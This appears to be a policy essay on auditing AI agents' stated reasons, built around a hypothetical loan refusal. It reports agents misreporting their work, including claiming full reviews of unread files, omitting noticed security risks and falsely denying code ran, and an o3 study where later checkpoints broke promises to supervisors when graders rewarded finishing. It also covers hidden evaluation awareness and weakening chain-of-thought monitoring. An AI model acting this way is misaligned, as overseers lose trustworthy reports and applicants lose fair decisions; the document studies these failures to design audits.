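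Korbak and colleagues also warned that chain of thought could become harder to monitor. Training that rewards only correct results could let the text drift away from readable English, training on the text itself could make it less honest, and new designs could let models reason without text. There are already signs that monitorability is declining. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers may be able to resist the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training directly for monitorability improved it, and links the gains to greater faithfulness, but it is unclear how well those gains survive further training.

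### Changing the evidence

A tester can change the evidence and see whether the agent's answer changes with it, rather than judging the agent's words. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with agents that analyse biological data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark based on published studies. Each question comes with data on which genes are active in individual cells.

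For every question, they chose in advance a statistic that identifies the answer the data support. They then made three altered versions of the files:

- In the neutral version, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the labels, so the data still supported the same answer.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting a gene.
- In the reversed version, they edited the data to support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

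They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also had to remove clues to the edits, because during development one agent had discovered a swap from a file name left in a compressed file's header.

The same agent then answered each question from each version, starting afresh every time. Zhang and Li combined the results into a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA):

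*EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c and ( a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W) ) and a(R) = c′ ]*

Here E, W and R are the intact, withdrawn and reversed data, a( ) is the agent's answer, c is the correct option and c′ is the option the reversed data support. Flag(W) means the agent reported that the withdrawn data could not support an answer. To count, an agent must answer c on the intact data, react when the data are withdrawn, and switch to c′ when they are reversed.

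| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Flagged withdrawn evidence | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni, using Sonnet 5 | 100% | Not tested | 28% | 67% | 39% |

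The Claude agents in the first three rows averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged only 41%. Chance variation doesn't explain the gap, since the neutral edits changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. Haiku scored highest partly because it often changed its answer after the data was withdrawn without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure that requires such a report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

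Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the explanation. On ten questions about named genes, Zhang and Li replaced the names with meaningless codes. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. With data, they were about as accurate as before, and they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could read the evidence all along, but what they already knew about the genes had competed with it. A lender's agent with a strong expectation about small bakeries might reject a letter that contradicts it for the same reason.

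### The missing gene

One benchmark question asked which gene had identified the cells that line blood vessels (endothelial cells) in a human hamstring tendon. After Zhang and Li deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data, Opus 5.5 noticed that it was "not in the dataset's gene list" but chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave the answer full marks.

They then swapped the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, so that the data pointed to PAX7. Across all the agents, 16 runs had answered correctly on the intact data, but only five of them switched to PAX7. Of those five, only the three Haiku runs had also flagged the missing gene. Evidence-grounded accuracy on this question was therefore 3 out of 16.

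Opus was honest about how it had chosen its answer. The question was partly at fault because it had no option for missing evidence. When Zhang and Li added one, the Claude agents never chose it when the data was intact, but chose it in 57% of the runs where data had been withdrawn. A lender's agent that can only approve or refuse has the same problem, and might do better if it could also ask for a readable copy of the letter.

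An agent can score low on evidence-grounded accuracy and still use good judgement. In another reversed file, Sonnet 5 found a gene typical of the eye's rod cells mostly in cone cells. It decided that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered from known biology. It stated a good reason for discounting the evidence, since the researchers had tampered with that column. But suspicion of the data can't account for most of the failures. Agents followed reversals only slightly more often when the result looked biologically ordinary (67% of runs), and in most runs where they kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

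The agents were more forthcoming when they had to state on a form, in every run, whether the data supported their answer. They claimed full support in 84% of the runs that followed a reversal and in only 13% of those that kept the old answer. A required field can therefore reveal doubts that an agent leaves out of its free text.

### What one run can't show

Zhang and Li prove that nobody can tell from a single run whether an answer followed the evidence. For any log and answer, there could be two agents that produce both from the original file but respond differently to an altered one. Suppose two agents read the bakery's unsigned letter, write that they discounted it because it was unsigned, and refuse the loan. If the letter were signed, one would approve the loan and the other would still refuse. A reviewer with only the original log sees the same text from both agents, so must give both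 the same verdict and be wrong about one.

One run can still disprove a stated reason. If a complete log shows that the agent never opened the letter, the letter's missing signature can't have caused the refusal. The proof also applies only to reviewers who rely on the log and the answer, so it doesn't rule out learning more from the model's internal activity.

Reviewers can do worse than the proof requires. When Zhang and Li gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original answer and asked it to grade the runs on reversed data, it usually preferred runs that ignored the evidence. Runs that followed the evidence scored higher only about 12% of the time. Telling the grader that an answer must rest on the agent's own analysis raised this to 83%. A lender that has a second model review refusals should therefore avoid telling that model which decision the lender considers correct.

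### Testing a stated rejection

The same approach can test the agent's refusal to lend to the bakery. The agent said it discounted the letter because the signature was missing, so the tester supplies a signed letter, changes nothing else in the file and runs the same agent again. In the earlier arithmetic, the agent's doubt about the letter kept the chance that the business was sound at 65%, below the 70% needed for a loan. If the missing signature caused all of that doubt, the signed letter should raise the chance to 80% and the agent should approve the loan.

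One rerun isn't enough, because agents can vary from run to run. On four synthetic genetics problems in Zhang and Li's study, repeated runs of the Claude agents on the same data agreed only 47% of the time. The tester should run both versions several times and add a neutral version, such as a fresh scan of the unsigned letter, to help rule out that the agent approved just because the signed copy was easier to read. Suppose the agent refuses in all ten runs with the original letter and all ten with the fresh scan, but approves in nine of ten with the signed one. That is good evidence that the signature mattered in this case, though the agent may have had other reasons too.

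If the agent still refuses, its stated reason may be false, but there are other possibilities to rule out first.

| Why a signed letter might not change the refusal | How to check |
|---|---|
| The agent never received the signature, because its tools extract only typed text | Read what the tool returned |
| Other evidence, such as missed rent, outweighs the letter | Supply a letter with no defects and see whether the agent still refuses |
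| Another defect is enough to discount the letter | Repair every plausible defect, then put them back one at a time |
| The missing signature never mattered | Conclude this only after ruling out the others |

The third possibility is the hardest to handle. Suppose the agent discounts any unsigned letter and any letter from an accountant the applicant pays. The bakery's letter has both defects. The agent would still refuse if the letter were signed, because the bakery pays the accountant, or if an independent accountant sent it unsigned. Testing one repair at a time would therefore suggest that neither reason affected the decision, although each was enough for a refusal.

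The tester can find such reasons by starting with a letter the agent accepts and restoring one defect at a time. For example, the agent approves the loan when the letter is signed and comes from an independent accountant, but refuses it if only the signature is removed or only the accountant is changed. Other defects lead to refusal only in combination, so repairing either one is enough to get the loan approved. With five possible defects, testing every combination would take 31 new versions of the letter. Repairing each defect alone, repairing all of them, and then restoring each alone would take 11, but could miss more complicated combinations.

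Models can also have several internal ways of reaching the same answer. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144. The model still answered 12, perhaps because it had also memorised the result. Deleting a written step therefore has the same ambiguity as repairing one defect. The deletion can also leave text unlike anything the model would write, which makes the model's response hard to interpret. Changing the letter is less likely to cause that problem, since signed letters are ordinary documents.

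Zhang and Li's reversed data also suggest checking whether the agent applies its reason consistently. The tester could add to a strong application an unsigned letter from the accountant warning that profits will stay low. If the agent rejects a helpful letter for lacking a signature but refuses the strong application because of an unsigned warning, the missing signature is probably an excuse. Some difference in treatment would be fair, because anyone forging a letter for an applicant would write a favourable one.

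### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Two testers can study the same stated reason and reach opposite conclusions. Shanklin and colleagues compared eight measures of whether an explanation is faithful to a model and showed that some of them rank the same explanations in opposite orders. One measure checks whether the model's score falls when the factors named in an explanation are removed, while another checks whether the score holds up when only those factors are kept. The researchers studied lists and rankings of factors, not written reasoning, but a defect named in a letter works much like a listed factor.

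Suppose the agent gives the bakery a refusal score of 0.9, but would give 0.2 if it took the letter at face value. The letter is unsigned and comes from an accountant the bakery pays. The agent cites only the missing signature as its reason for discounting the letter.

| How the defects work | Score after signing the letter | Score with the missing signature as the only defect | Does removing the reason lower the score? | Is the reason enough by itself? |
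|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Both are needed | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | No |

In the first row, the stated reason fails the removal test and passes the sufficiency test, and in the second row the results are reversed. The results are correct in both rows because the two tests measure different things.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these disagreements arise because "faithful" is an incomplete instruction. Everyone agrees that the explanation should match the model's behaviour, but someone still has to decide what the explanation claims, which altered cases to compare, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues think these choices should depend on the explanation's purpose.

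The bakery wants to know whether adding the signature would get it the loan, which is what the removal test checks. An examiner looking for a pretext would care more about whether the missing signature could have justified the refusal by itself. If either defect alone is enough for a refusal, the agent has given a genuine reason, but adding the signature wouldn't get the bakery the loan. A rule that requires faithful reasons should therefore specify which test to use, or a lender could report whichever one its agent passes.

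### Reading internal activity

Reruns are less useful if an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, but tools that read its internal activity might reveal that suspicion. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from that description. When they used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and they corroborated these findings with other methods.

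Training for natural language autoencoders rewards accurate reconstruction of a model's activations from a text description, but does not directly reward faithful descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this to the problem with chain of thought, where training rewards the right answer and the model can reach it without following its written steps. A description might contain enough information to reconstruct the activations and still be a poor guide to what they do.

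Even an accurate reading of the agent's internal activity might show only that it was suspicious of the accountant before it wrote anything about a signature, not that this suspicion caused the refusal. To find out, researchers would have to change that activity and see whether the decision changed, which is another counterfactual test. Barez and colleagues note that the more precise methods for doing this often scale poorly, while less demanding ones give coarse results or only correlations.

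Anthropic's interpretability team, which includes Lindsey, has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to building tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey thinks these tools are becoming more urgent as models write down less of their reasoning, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, a lender could use internal readings from the agent to decide which refusals to rerun, but shouldn't treat those readings as proof of the agent's reasons.

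### Would people pass?

People also misreport their reasons. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the defendant's character swayed the judges, but their written reasons discussed precedent and policy. It may seem unfair to require an AI agent to report its reasons accurately when judges don't.

Barez and colleagues defend the higher standard on three grounds. First, important human decisions can be checked against other evidence, such as official documents, while people often accept a model's reasoning unchecked. Second, training can teach a model to hide its aims when it writes out its reasoning, which people don't normally learn to do. Third, researchers may inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unlawful or immoral with a person. The first ground is weaker for lending, since few documents record a loan officer's private doubts about an accountant.

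A stronger reason to ask more of agents is that their decisions can be repeated. A loan officer who has refused the bakery can't forget the file and judge it afresh with a signed letter. Spamann and Klöhn had to give different versions of their case to different judges, which revealed a bias in the group but not which judges had it. A lender that has kept the file, the instructions and the exact version of the model can already rerun a refusal with a signed letter, giving each version of the file to the same agent with no memory of the others. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, expects that progress in interpretability and related research may eventually let courts verify the substance of official decisions in ways that are impossible with human administrators.

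## How agents and their operators could comply in form only

Testing a stated reason by rerunning the decision with altered evidence takes effort, so most of an agent's reasons will go unchecked. An agent or its operator could then meet a duty to give reasons with entries that tell the reader little. The evidence on stock wording and altered records comes from companies and their staff, so applying it to agents is an inference. Researchers have directly observed agents giving incomplete reports, and have measured how far one model follows whoever scores it.

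### Stock reasons at scale

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the statements of reasons that platforms send users to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Brandes found 4,703,188,975 of these statements listed in the EU's public database on 16 November 2026. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), each statement stays on the search page for only 180 days, so platforms were filing about 26 million a day. In a separate six-month summary, the Commission reported that 42% of decisions were fully automated. The most common category was "other violation" of the platform's terms.

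*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed around the 2024 European elections. The platforms always filled in the required fields, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never used any of the optional ones. On average, platforms put 43% of their early statements and 41% of their later ones in a vague category that covers everything from nudity to language restrictions. Specific labels helped when platforms used them. LinkedIn moderated unusually many comments one day in September 2024 and labelled them as harmful to civic debate or elections, so the researchers could tell what had happened. They mostly couldn't explain the other surges they examined.

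Brandes examined the wording of one statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18, the platform gave no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule it cited. Under a stricter reading the number was 24, and in the remaining statement the platform explained that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. The sample is tiny, and 23 of the statements came from a single day. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person repeated the work. Brandes also worked from public entries rather than the statements users received, which may contain more detail.

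The design of the form is probably part of the problem. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the database's catch-all category has subcategories, such as age restrictions, that overlap with its specific categories. Any post that breaks a specific rule in the platform's terms also breaks the terms, so the specific label and the catch-all label are both true, and the platform has no guidance on which to choose. A form that let a lender's agent tick "other concerns about the source" instead of "letter unsigned" would have the same weakness.

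Users have appealed platforms' decisions despite the thin reasons given. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* summarises Commission figures showing that platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of 165 million internal appeals. The figures don't show that the platforms' statements of reasons helped. A user can often contest a removal without much explanation because they know what they posted. The bakery may need more explanation to contest its agent's decision, because it knows what its accountant wrote but not how the agent interpreted it.

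None of this evidence measures how agents word their reasons. But an agent could easily write that a letter was "inconsistent with other information in the file", which would fit almost any rejected letter, much like the stock reasons on lenders' checklists. Software that checks only a record's structure would accept even less explanation. Brandes took a decision record in a published format and blanked everything the format's rules allowed. The record still passed, though all 19 fields meant to explain the decision were empty.

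### What reports and logs leave out

Agents often fail to report that they skipped something. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. A lender's agent that behaved this way could claim to have considered the bakery's whole application when it had never opened the accountant's letter.

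A report has to leave out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents mentioned an average of 9.4% of their actions in their reports on 5,115 sessions, but the median session had 59 actions, and a report listing them all would have been as long as the log. It is more worrying when an agent leaves out a problem it noticed. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes 62 trials in which agents set off planted code. The agents expressed awareness of a security risk in 46 of these trials but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports, and in three of those reports they falsely denied that the code had run.

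An auditor could read the full log instead, but the log may be incomplete too. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a log written only by the party under audit can't show that nothing is missing. Suppose the log for the bakery's application lists the tax return and the rent records but no letter. The letter may never have arrived, or the lender's software may have failed to record it. The log could be identical in both cases, so an auditor who has nothing else can't tell which happened. A digital signature doesn't help, because it protects only the entries in the log.

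The proof assumes that the audited party may omit events but never invents them, and that any outside records are accurate. One reliable outside record of the letter's arrival would be enough to show that the log is incomplete, but to show that it is complete, the auditor would need evidence that rules out any unrecorded document. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the argument with an email agent whose records they made up, so the example doesn't show how often real logs have gaps.

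Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found such gaps. They examined sixteen frameworks for running agents, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They also compared the records with their own log of the messages between model and software. One framework, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool request at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, tool requests were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Nobody had tried to hide anything, and every entry that remained was true. Across all the frameworks tested, 33 of 365 records had gaps or errors that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those records were SWE-agent's.

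Platforms' records also disagree with one another. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the statements that platforms filed in the EU database with the totals in their own transparency reports for the second half of 2025. The table shows, in millions, the actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

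| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |

The comparison can't show which figure is right, and platforms may have classified the same actions differently in the two places. For example, Snapchat filed 1.76 million statements about actions prompted by users' notices, but counted only 2,961 such actions in its own report. Different labels can't explain the whole gap, though, because Snapchat's statements of every kind totaled only about 2.4 million. These are failures of companies' reporting systems and aren't evidence about agents, but they suggest that a lender's count of its agent's explanations could also fall far short of the number of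 decisions.

### Writing for the grader

An agent might also write whatever it expects its reviewer to reward. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if a grader, usually an automated one, scores it highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training teaches a model to do what the grader rewards even when its developer wants something else.

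Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. For one copy of each version, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For another, they said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

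| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator. In tests of harmless coding-style choices, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks.

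OpenAI didn't release these versions of o3, and the researchers didn't study reasons for rejecting evidence. But they count a monitor that checks a model in use as a kind of grader, and a lender's reviewer would play a similar role. Training an agent to give reasons that look good can make those reasons less truthful. If the lender trained its agent on reviewers' scores, and the reviewers preferred specific, professional reasons, the agent might learn to cite a missing signature whenever a letter lacked one, whether or not its absence had affected the decision.

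The late version mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so what reviewers reward matters. But a model that is honest for this reason may stop when it doesn't expect to be checked.

### Reviewers who believe the record

Reviewers could reward truthful reasons only if they could recognise them. Dai and colleagues gave records of coding agents' work to three AI models and a panel of people. With the records, the models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74–91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. But they overestimated the share of their citations that rested on something besides the agent's own words by 18–55 percentage points.

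The researchers then altered one passage in each of 115 records by removing it, rewriting it or adding something that never happened. They asked readers whether each record had been changed.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

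Gemini caught the most alterations, mainly because it flagged passages indiscriminately. The people missed nearly two-thirds of the alterations. These rates apply to carefully made alterations, which the researchers had revised until a strong model could not reliably pick them out.

Whether a reviewer catches a false statement also depends on the question it is asked. In another test, the researchers took 14 records and added to each a sentence that the agent had never written. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 when asked whether the records were faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. A loan officer who asks a second model why the agent refused the bakery may therefore get only the agent's stated reason, with no warning that it could be false.

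This is only indirect evidence that a fluent explanation would persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong decision. Dai and colleagues didn't compare well-written explanations with poor ones, and their readers didn't have to approve or overturn anything. A loan officer might also be better at spotting a bad reason for refusing a loan than the panel was at spotting a changed line in a coding log.

### Operators who change the record

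The people who run an agent may have their own reasons to make its record look better. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues used an online platform to recruit 100 professionals who worked with algorithmic systems, and surveyed them about their organisations' record-keeping. Of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the change positive, and some described colleagues becoming more careful. But 23 of the 100 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

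That is a single account, and it concerns records people kept, not an agent's reasons. Brandes cites the survey as showing that some respondents described falsified records, but Chappidi and colleagues mention falsification only as something employees may do. Some of the resistance was also innocent, since one respondent said colleagues avoided record-keeping because they struggled with the technology.

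A lender would have more control over its agent's record than over its employees' memories, because it chooses the software that writes the record. Dai and colleagues tested what such control allows by modifying a coding tool called aider. In 14 runs, the modified tool left the model's reply out of its record, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. A seal they had added to reveal later tampering detected no problem in any of the 28 runs, because the records were false from the start. The test doesn't show that any operator has done this. If one did, outsiders might learn of it only from internal documents, as they did in the census case.

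## How a reasons duty for agents could work

An agent's account of the evidence it rejected is worth little unless someone else can check it. So a duty to give reasons needs rules for the software and people around the agent, as well as for what the agent writes. The table shows one possible design. Court decisions or experiments support most of its parts separately, but nobody appears to have tried them together.

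| Part of the duty | Proposal | What supports it | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Full reasons for any rejected item that would have changed the decision | Courts make agencies answer comments that could change a rule | That reruns can reliably find these items |
| List of evidence | Separate software lists what arrived and compares it with the agent's record | Tests on coding agents by Dai and colleagues | That it would work as well on loan files |
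| Content | A specific reason, and what would change the agent's mind | Social Security's rule on medical opinions, and the gene-network experiments | That agents can fill in every field usefully |
| Timing | Reasons before the action, with later additions marked | The Supreme Court's DACA decision, and Liu's experiments with judges | That writing first helps models as it helped judges |
| Checks | Reruns on a random sample | Zhang and Li's tests with altered data | How many false reasons a rerun would detect |
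| Consequences | A fresh decision, human review or suspension | Results of remands in immigration and benefits cases | When each consequence should apply |

### Which rejections need a reason

The agent should give full reasons for rejecting an item if accepting it at face value would have changed the decision. This is narrower than the Sixth Circuit's rule in *Wilson*, which made Social Security judges explain how they weighed a treating doctor's opinion even if deciding the case again would probably lead to the same result. An agent could easily meet the broader rule, but the few explanations that mattered would be harder to find.

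Separate software should test which items qualify, because the agent may misjudge them. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted one document at a time from an agent's search results and replayed the run from that point. How useful a document looked on its own did not predict its effect on the rest of the run. In the bakery's case, the software should rerun the application with an instruction to treat the accountant's letter as accurate. In the earlier arithmetic, accepting the letter raises the chance that the business is sound from 65% to 80%, above the 70% needed for a loan, so the letter is material.

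*ReplayRCA* (2026) allows for chance variation by pairing each altered rerun with a placebo, which repeats the agent's original action and then lets the agent continue afresh. The lender could run the application five times with the instruction and five times without it, and treat the letter as material if approvals are clearly more common with the instruction.

Testing every item separately would be expensive, but the lender can first screen for material items by rerunning the refusal with all the rejected favourable items accepted. If the agent still refuses, and extra favourable evidence never makes approval less likely, then no single item would have changed the result. If the agent approves, the lender tests the items one by one. If no single item changes the result but several together do, the agent should explain why it rejected each of those.

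The same test should apply to approvals. If an agent dismisses a record of missed rent and approves a loan it would otherwise have refused, it should explain why it dismissed the record. Otherwise the agent could avoid giving reasons by accepting every doubtful letter. The test still doesn't cover cases where the agent accepts a forged letter that nothing else in the file contradicts, because the agent hasn't rejected any evidence.

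### Listing what the agent received

Reruns can't test an item that nobody knows the agent received, so software outside the agent's control should keep its own list of what the agent receives. Dai and colleagues tried this by logging everything that passed between a coding agent's software and its model, then comparing that log with the agent's record in both directions. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations in previously unseen records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. In a separate test without the log, the best AI reader caught about half of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Giving AI readers the log did not help them name the fault the agent had been working on, so a program should make the comparison instead of an AI reader.

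In the bakery's case, the lender needs three lists: the documents the bakery uploaded, the text that reached the model, and the entries in the agent's record. If the letter is on the first list but not the second, the scanner probably failed. If its text reached the model but the agent made no entry for it, the agent passed over it. In either case, the lender can fix the omission before it sends a refusal.

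Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a simple measure of coverage:

*C = M ÷ N*

N is the number of events that should appear in the log, and M is the number that do. If the bakery uploads four documents and the agent's log covers three, C is 75%. The lender must take N from the upload receipts. If it counted only the documents in the log, N would be three and C would be 100%, because the missing letter would be left out of both N and M. Even a correct C of 100% shows only that the agent logged every document, not that it used them.

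A lender that controls all three lists could still falsify them. The bakery's copy of its upload receipt is one safeguard. Records kept by the company that supplies the model may be another, since in Dai and colleagues' test the company's stored copy of every call matched the outside log exactly. Neither record would reveal evidence that the agent never searched for, so an agent that does its own research should also record its search terms.

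### The bakery's record

The agent should have to say whether it discounted or outweighed an item of evidence, because a vague reason can hide a doubt about honesty. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how this may have happened with Chinook, a tool Canadian immigration officers use to process applications. An officer who doubts an applicant's honesty must contact the applicant before refusing, but one who thinks the evidence is insufficient can refuse without doing so. The paper quotes an observation from one court case that wording about credibility was giving way to wording about insufficient evidence as Chinook's standard reasons spread.

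An agent could evade the duty in the same way by writing "outweighed" whenever it distrusts a source. The rerun that triggers the duty can expose this, because if the agent approves the loan when it accepts the letter at face value, other evidence did not outweigh the letter.

The table shows an invented record for the accountant's letter, beside a version in stock wording.

| Field | Specific entry | Boilerplate entry |
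|---|---|---|
| Item | Letter from the bakery's accountant, one page, all text readable | Supporting documents |
| What it supports | Profits were low last year because of a one-off equipment purchase | The applicant's case |
| Treatment | Discounted | Considered |
| Reason | The bakery pays the accountant, and nothing else in the file confirms the purchase | Inconsistent with other information in the file |
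| What each explanation predicts | If the purchase was a one-off, earlier profits should be normal and there should be an invoice. If the business is weak, earlier profits should be low too. The file has one year's tax return, which fits both | Not applicable |
| What would change the treatment | An invoice for the equipment, or a bank statement showing the payment | Further information may be considered |
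| Result if accepted, filled in by the rerun software | Approved in 5 of 5 runs, against 0 of 5 without the instruction | Not tested |

With the specific entry, the bakery knows it can respond by sending the invoice. The entry also reveals a weakness in the refusal. We would expect low profits last year whether the accountant is right or wrong, so the tax return is poor evidence against the letter. The lender might ask for earlier returns instead of refusing.

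The prediction field is based on experiments by Gogleva and colleagues, in which models often failed to work out what each explanation predicted. The lender's staff should therefore write predictions for common situations, such as a one-off purchase or a seasonal dip, and leave the agent to compare them with the file. The form must also let the agent record that the evidence fits both explanations. When the researchers asked models whether to keep or drop a working hypothesis after an uninformative result, the models dropped it in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. A form that required a verdict on every item would probably encourage this mistake.

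A useful test for boilerplate, from Brandes, is whether the text would be equally true of any decision of the same type on the same ground. Software can detect some boilerplate by comparing records. When Brandes reread five example records written for an earlier project, every text entry about how to challenge the decision was identical, although the examples ranged from image licensing to clinical trials. Each record looked fine by itself. But an agent can defeat a search for repeated text by rewording a stock reason each time. A harder test would be to show a reader the agent's reason and several applicants' letters, and ask which letter the reason is about.

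### Writing reasons before acting

The agent should complete the record before the lender sends the refusal. Under the rule from the Supreme Court's DACA decision, the lender could then tell the bakery which kinds of invoice it accepts, but it could not switch to the objection that the letter was unsigned.

Ideally, the agent would write its reasons before it decides, not just before the lender acts. In Liu's experiments, judges showed less bias when they wrote their reasons before deciding. But the software can't find the material items until the agent has decided, so the agent could work in stages. It would write a one-line note on each document as it reads, such as "applicant's own accountant, no invoice", and then reach a provisional decision. The software would find the material items, and the agent would expand its notes on them into full entries before the lender acts. A reason that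 appears in the full entry but not in the earlier note may be a rationalisation, so the software should mark it as late.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposed format for agents' reasoning records, would make such additions visible. Nobody can edit a stored record. To correct one, an agent adds a linked revision, and the original stays readable.

The time on a record also needs outside support, because whoever writes the record can write a false time. The lender could compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and store it with another organisation before sending the refusal. If the lender rewrote the record after the bakery complained, the new version would not match the hash. Brömme points out that this method proves that the record existed by a certain time, but not that its contents are true.

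### Checking a random sample

The field that records what would change the agent's treatment of the evidence makes its reason testable. The agent wrote that an invoice would lead it to believe the letter, so a checker adds a realistic invoice, reruns the application and sees whether the refusal becomes an approval. As with the trigger, the checker needs control runs. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about videos. It scrambles the images an agent relied on and compares the results with sham reruns that leave the images intact. It counts the evidence as having an effect only if scrambling changes the answer more often than the sham reruns do.

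The rerun must also reproduce the original conditions. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that testers should measure how closely a rerun matches the original run instead of assuming that it does. It also warns against changing what an agent saw while keeping the effects of what it did next. Suppose the agent distrusted the letter and ordered a second credit report, and that request lowered the bakery's score. A rerun with the invoice added and the lower score still in the file would combine two histories. The checker should restart from before the agent read the letter.

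Checking every reason this thoroughly would be slow, but a random sample can show whether false reasons are common. If a fraction *p* of records contain a false reason, each check detects a false reason with probability *d*, and the lender checks *n* records, then:

*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ*

The part in brackets is the chance that one check finds nothing, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* checks find nothing. If 2% of records give false reasons and checks always detect them, the chance that 150 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The table shows what happens when checks miss some false reasons.

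| Share of false reasons that a check detects | Chance that 150 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 149 |
| 80% | 91% | 186 |
| 50% | 78% | 299 |
| 25% | 53% | 598 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on how many loans the lender handles, so 150 checks are about as informative for a large bank as for a small one. But they help few individual applicants. If 200 of 10,000 refusals (2%) give false reasons, 150 checks would find about three of them. Applicants should therefore be able to request a check of their own refusal.

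False alarms are a bigger problem than the formula suggests. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested a checker called Sauron on planted failures in personal-assistant tasks. It detected 97% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the faultless runs. Even with rates this good, a check on 150 records with three false reasons would flag about three false reasons and about three true ones. An agent that never gave a false reason would have a 95% chance of at least one flag over 150 records. The lender should repeat the test on every flagged record, with more runs and a different altered document, before it concludes that the agent's reason was false.

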